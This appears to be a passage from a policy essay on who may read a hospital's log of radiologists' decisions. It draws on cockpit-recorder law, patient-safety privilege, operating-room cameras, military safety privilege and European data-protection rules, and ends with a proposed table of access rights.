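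Such rankings can also be wrong. Suppose two radiologists each take 60 seconds to read a routine scan and 180 to read a trauma scan. The first reads 90% routine scans and averages 72 seconds. The second works nights, when half the scans are trauma cases, and averages 120. The second appears to take two-thirds longer per scan, although both work at the same speed.

A detailed log also makes it easy to find grounds for dismissing someone. A radiologist who reads 60 scans a night for 200 nights leaves 12,000 cases in the log. If the radiologist hurried 1% of those cases, a manager who wants to dismiss them can find 120 damaging entries, even though colleagues might have as many.

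### Effects on the people recorded

Most of the evidence comes from surveys about recording in operating rooms. In *Current perspectives on video and audio recording inside the surgical operating room*, 58.5% of respondents thought video was unlikely to change how they behaved during surgery, but only 34.2% thought so when sound was added. Still, 75.4% thought their surgical methods were unlikely to change, so they probably expected recording to affect how they talked more than how they operated. That could make surgery less safe if, for example, nurses stopped questioning surgeons aloud, because those questions can catch mistakes.

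Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, surveyed 699 French operating-room staff. About 80% expected recording to increase stress, and a similar share feared that managers would use it for surveillance and control. Few had worked with a recorder, and fewer than 40% of those who opened the questionnaire completed it, so these figures may overstate the worry. Concerns also vary by country. *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery*, a review, reports that Danish staff worried little about data safety, while Canadian staff worried more about that and about lawsuits. American staff in *Interprofessional staff perspectives on the adoption of OR black box technology* most often mentioned psychological safety, privacy and loss of trust.

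These are expectations, but Danish air traffic control offers some evidence of actual behaviour. In 2001 Denmark made controllers' incident reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The law also made reporting compulsory, so we cannot attribute the whole increase to the protection, but controllers had clearly left many incidents unreported before.

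### Cockpit recordings

Shortly before Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed on take-off in 1988, its crew joked about flight attendants' dating habits and about getting the joke onto the recorder in case they crashed. According to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026), the release of the audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress responded by banning the release of cockpit recordings.

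Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio or video but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. It does so at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when it publishes most of its other factual reports.

A different section of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code covers lawsuits. Neither side can normally obtain the cockpit recording. A judge may make an exception after reviewing it in private and deciding that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary. The judge must then limit it to people who need it for the case and seal it if it becomes evidence. These rules let victims get the facts they need for a trial without the pilots' last words being broadcast. Nobody may use the NTSB's accident report in a suit for damages.

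The ban has a gap that also matters for decision logs. One Mile at a Time's *FAA Extends Cockpit Voice Recorder Rule To 25 Hours, Despite Pilot Pushback* quotes the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, objecting that the law binds the NTSB but does not stop airlines from disclosing recordings. The article finds this objection strange because an airline has little reason to publish them, but an airline might well have a reason to use them against a pilot. A hospital likewise holds the log on its own servers, so a rule that binds only outside investigators would not protect radiologists from their employer.

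Pilots have opposed cockpit video for decades. The NTSB's chairman recommended it in April 2000, according to The Air Current. After a crash that killed three people in 2019, investigators could not establish what the aircraft's displays had shown the crew. They said a camera could have provided this information, according to Air Freight News. In HeraldNet's *Pilots fight cockpit cameras*, a union representative calls cameras "very intrusive". The Air Line Pilots Association says that pilots accepted voice recorders in the 1960s after similar promises of restricted use, and that those promises were later broken.

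The investigators could use an automatic record of the display state to answer their question about the displays without filming anyone, but it would not show them what the captain did, which they also wanted to know.

Even careful publication can reveal protected material. After UPS Flight 2976 crashed in Louisville in 2025, the NTSB published spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording, while trying to identify a ringing sound. In May 2026, people used AI tools to turn the pictures back into approximate cockpit audio. One of them, who said he knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes. The NTSB closed its public files on every investigation while it looked for other such images, and 41 files were still under review at the end of the month. A hospital that publishes charts from its log should assume someone will try to recover names from them.

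### Patient-safety privilege and operating-room recorders

Legal privilege keeps certain records or statements from being used in court or disciplinary proceedings. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gave American hospitals a federal privilege for safety work. A hospital can send reports and analyses of errors to a registered patient safety organisation, and claimants then generally cannot obtain them or use them in court. The hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith. A criminal court can still order disclosure if a judge finds, after a private review, that the material contains evidence of a crime, is relevant and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

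The privilege does not cover the patient's chart or other records that exist separately from the safety work, even if the hospital sends copies to the safety organisation. A decision log that the hospital keeps for everyday use is therefore probably unprotected, though the safety team's analysis of it can be protected. Storing the log separately from the clinical notes, as a lawyer quoted by Epstein Becker Green recommends, does not make it privileged.

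A radiologist who types "did not open the earlier scan, forty cases waiting" as an override reason has probably created an ordinary record that a claimant can obtain. The same words in a report to the safety team could be privileged. Before staff start using the log, the hospital should explain how this affects what they should write in it, and give them a quick way to send safety reports.

Stanford Hospital has used recorders in some of its operating rooms since June 2022. AAMC's *Why every operating room needs a black box*, an opinion article by a supporter of the system, says that staff were promised the recordings would not be used for personnel decisions or to compare individuals. The software blurs faces, distorts voices and deletes the recordings after 30 days. In one case, the nurses' count showed that a needle was missing, and the surgical team could not find it. The recording showed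 that nurses from two shifts had both counted the same packet, so no needle was missing, and the hospital changed its counting procedure.

The promised protection is uncertain. According to the article, the hospital believes federal law keeps the recordings out of lawsuits, but nobody had tested this. The law professor Richard Epstein told Advisory Board (2023) that "nobody knows what will happen" if a claimant asks for such data. Blurring also does little to hide a surgeon from colleagues who can look up who was operating in that room. Stanford was still deciding how to handle serious misconduct on a recording, such as a staff member speaking inappropriately to a colleague. It would be better to settle that before recording starts.

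A South Korean law in force since September 2023 requires hospitals to record operations under general anaesthesia if the patient asks, with exceptions such as emergencies and high-risk surgery. Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Installation of CCTV in Hospital Operating Rooms Starting from the 25th* reports that investigators, courts and the state's medical mediation agency can obtain the footage, and that anyone else needs the consent of everyone recorded. Hospitals must keep the footage for at least 30 days. According to Asia Business Daily's *Pre-Implementation Adjustments?*, doctors objected that cameras would encourage defensive medicine, while patient groups said 30 days was too short and there were too many exceptions.

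### Separate safety and legal investigations in the military

After a serious accident, the US Air Force can run two investigations. A safety board looks for causes to prevent a repeat. An accident investigation board then produces a report that commanders may use for discipline and lawyers may use in claims. The Air Force's *DAFI91-204* (2021) sets out the rules for the safety board.

The board can promise a witness confidentiality. The Air Force may not use the resulting statement, or the board's own analysis, for reprimands, performance reports, promotion decisions or liability claims. Investigators may offer the promise only to witnesses who seem reluctant to cooperate, and a witness who lies loses protection for the entire statement. The rules authorise promises for aviation, missile and friendly-fire accidents, among others, but do not list strikes that hit civilians by mistake.

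Raw recordings are treated differently. An animation made only from recorder data is not privileged, and the safety board passes its unprivileged evidence to the legal investigation. A targeting officer could therefore tell the safety board openly that they were exhausted, but the log of what they clicked would probably reach the legal investigation too.

The Air Force justifies the privilege by the need to find causes quickly and accurately. That argument is reasonable, but it does not measure how much more soldiers disclose under the privilege. Protected findings also cannot help people who never receive them. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, told Congress that the armed services had not routinely shared hazard and accident reports on the Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, with each other's units. An investigation of a crash that killed eight people in November 2023 found that the programme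 office had not passed on earlier findings about a gearbox risk. Moldafsky did not attribute the lack of sharing to the privilege, and poor organisation may explain it.

The models differ most in whether they protect the recording itself or what people later say about it.

| Model | Raw recording | Statements and analysis | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit recorder | Protected, but relevant transcript published | NTSB report barred from damages suits | Judge finds the recording necessary for a fair trial |
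| US patient-safety privilege | Usually unprotected | Protected | Evidence of a crime |
| Stanford's operating rooms | Protected by hospital policy; legal protection untested | Probably protected as safety work | None settled for serious misconduct |
| South Korea's operating rooms | Restricted | No special rule in the camera law | Investigators, courts, mediators, or everyone's consent |
| US Air Force | Usually unprivileged | Protected | False statements |

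### Limits on reusing employees' data

European law restricts employers more broadly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must state why it collects personal data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. A hospital that told its radiologists the log was for investigating accidents would struggle to justify using it to set bonuses. The regulation also requires organisations to collect only the data they need and delete it when they no longer need it. Radiologists can ask for a copy of their own data.

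Slosse and colleagues write that operating-room recording requires consent from patients and staff, who can later withdraw it. Consent is a poor basis for a decision log. European data-protection authorities have long warned that employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, and a log that any radiologist could opt out of would have gaps where investigators might need it most. A hospital would do better to rely on a legal duty or on its legitimate interest in safety, and to restrict how the log is used.

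A court may still consider data that was misused in breach of these limits. In 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that an employer could generally use openly recorded video to prove deliberate misconduct in a dismissal case, even if the recording did not fully comply with data-protection law. German works councils have a stronger safeguard, because an employer needs their agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. A council can agree to the log only on condition that ranking individuals is banned.

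The EU's AI Act adds a further limit once its high-risk rules apply. It classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so a hospital that used AI to score radiologists from the log could be running a second high-risk system, with separate legal duties to meet. The United States has no comparable general law on employees' data, so staff there depend more on contracts, unions and state law.

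### The case for disclosure

Victims have good reasons to distrust these protections. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force cited national security and refused to hand over its accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without looking at the report. Decades later, an engineer's daughter found a declassified copy. It described maintenance failures, and the families said it contained no real secrets. An appeals court still rejected their claim of fraud in 2005, because the Air Force might have withheld the report to protect details of the aircraft itself.

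Legislatures and voters have sometimes sided with patients. In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of harmful medical incidents. Hospitals later argued that the federal privilege overrode this right, but in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required. South Korea passed its camera law after footage showed how a patient named Kwon died following surgery.

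Patients also believe they have a claim to the data. Of the 132 patients in Slosse and colleagues' survey, 84.8% supported recording. Among those who had had complications, 70.2% wanted recordings available as legal evidence, compared with 47.1% of the others. The researchers recruited through patient associations, whose members may care more about this than most people. *Computer vision in surgery* cites interviews with 49 patients, 88% of whom felt that any ownership of the video belonged to them.

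Secrecy can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. The engineer who first noticed the problem with the UPS spectrograms thought the pilots sounded calmer and more professional in the audio than they seemed in the transcript. The cardiothoracic review reports that video helps clinicians in legal disputes more often than it harms them.

Military secrecy is the hardest case, because the organisation that made the mistake often decides what to classify. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) distinguishes internal transparency, where a force's own operators understand the system, from external transparency, where outsiders can examine it. She thinks armed forces are much more likely to accept internal transparency, and that an audit by a reputable third party would be ideal but is unlikely. She also accepts that too much openness could help an enemy poison the data or interfere with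 the system. But once a strike is over, that danger is a poor reason to hide the date on which somebody last checked the target.

### Inspectors, deadlines and summaries

An inspector with security clearance can read a secret log without publishing it. Britain uses this arrangement for its intelligence agencies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, inspects their use of surveillance powers and reports to the prime minister every year. The prime minister must publish the report but may leave out passages that would harm national security. An inspector of targeting logs would need a budget and a fixed term that the defence ministry could not cut, and should be able to tell the public when the ministry had removed passages from a report.

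Delayed release works for facts that are sensitive only for a while, such as the position of a unit. The delay needs a limit that the organisation cannot extend by itself. The unpublished Minab inquiry had no such limit. Title 49 sets one for foreign air accidents by requiring the NTSB to release its records when the country leading the investigation publishes its final report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first.

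Published summaries can spread the lessons without naming anyone. The Air Force's procedure for sanitising a safety report removes confidential statements, the date, the place, serial numbers and anything else that identifies the accident. According to its instruction, this cannot work for some widely publicised accidents. A sanitised summary is also of little use to a bereaved family, who need to know what happened in their case. They should get a separate account that leaves out only what would do specific harm.

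### The access table

The table below is a starting point for a hospital, with one row for armed forces. The time limits are judgements and will need to fit local law.

| Reader | Fields | Trigger | Length of access | Candour or accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Own entries, and a list of who has read them | None | As long as the log exists | Candour, because staff can detect misuse |
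| Safety team | All fields, with codes instead of names | Accident, audit or random sample | 90 days per case | Candour, because managers cannot see the entries |
| Line manager | Totals for groups of ten or more | Monthly report | Permanent | Candour, although a careless individual may go unnoticed |
| Disciplinary panel | Automatic entries for the case in question, with the name | Independent reviewer finds signs of deliberate or reckless conduct | Until the case closes | Accountability for misconduct, candour about honest mistakes |
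| Vendor | Inputs, outputs, versions and faults, without staff codes | Fault report or agreed check | 90 days | Candour, because the vendor cannot blame a named operator |
| Injured patient or family | Output, display state, response and times for their case | Serious harm or a request | Permanent copy | Accountability, although staff may write more guardedly |
| Court | Whatever the judge finds necessary | Court order | Until the case ends, with sensitive parts sealed | Accountability |
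| Cleared military inspector | All fields, including classified ones | Inspector's own decision | Until the inspection ends | Accountability, without public exposure |
| Public | Summary without staff or patients' names | Six months after a serious accident | Permanent | Accountability, with less detail |

The line manager's row will be the most contested. A manager could fairly object that patients suffer if nobody acts on a radiologist who skips half the images. The safety team can see that pattern under the radiologist's code, and should first arrange retraining through someone who holds the key to the codes. If the pattern continues or endangers patients, the team should refer the case to the independent reviewer. The reviewer should work outside the department and compare the radiologist with colleagues who had similar cases, so that nobody loses a job over 120 hurried readings out of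 12,000.

The hospital must not promise staff that the access limits in the table will always hold, because a court can override most of them. A radiologist who learns this only after a lawsuit will warn colleagues not to rely on those limits.

Every access needs its own entry, with the reader's identity, the time, the cases and fields opened, and the reference number of the trigger. South Korean standards for electronic medical records already cover the retention of access logs, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. The entries should also include the text of each search, because an investigation of the missed haemorrhage needs one case, whereas a search for everything radiologist R17 signed last year looks like a performance review. The software should block any search that collects many cases from one operator until a second person, outside the line of management, has approved it.

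Someone has to read the access log, and breaking the rules must have consequences. A staff representative and the data-protection officer could check the log together every month. The Air Force can prosecute service members who misuse privileged safety reports. South Korea's camera law allows up to five years in prison for leaking footage, according to The Nation Thailand's *Surveillance cameras to be a must in South Korean hospital operating rooms*. A hospital can instead use its employment contracts to bar managers from basing pay, discipline or dismissal on an entry obtained in a way the table does not permit.
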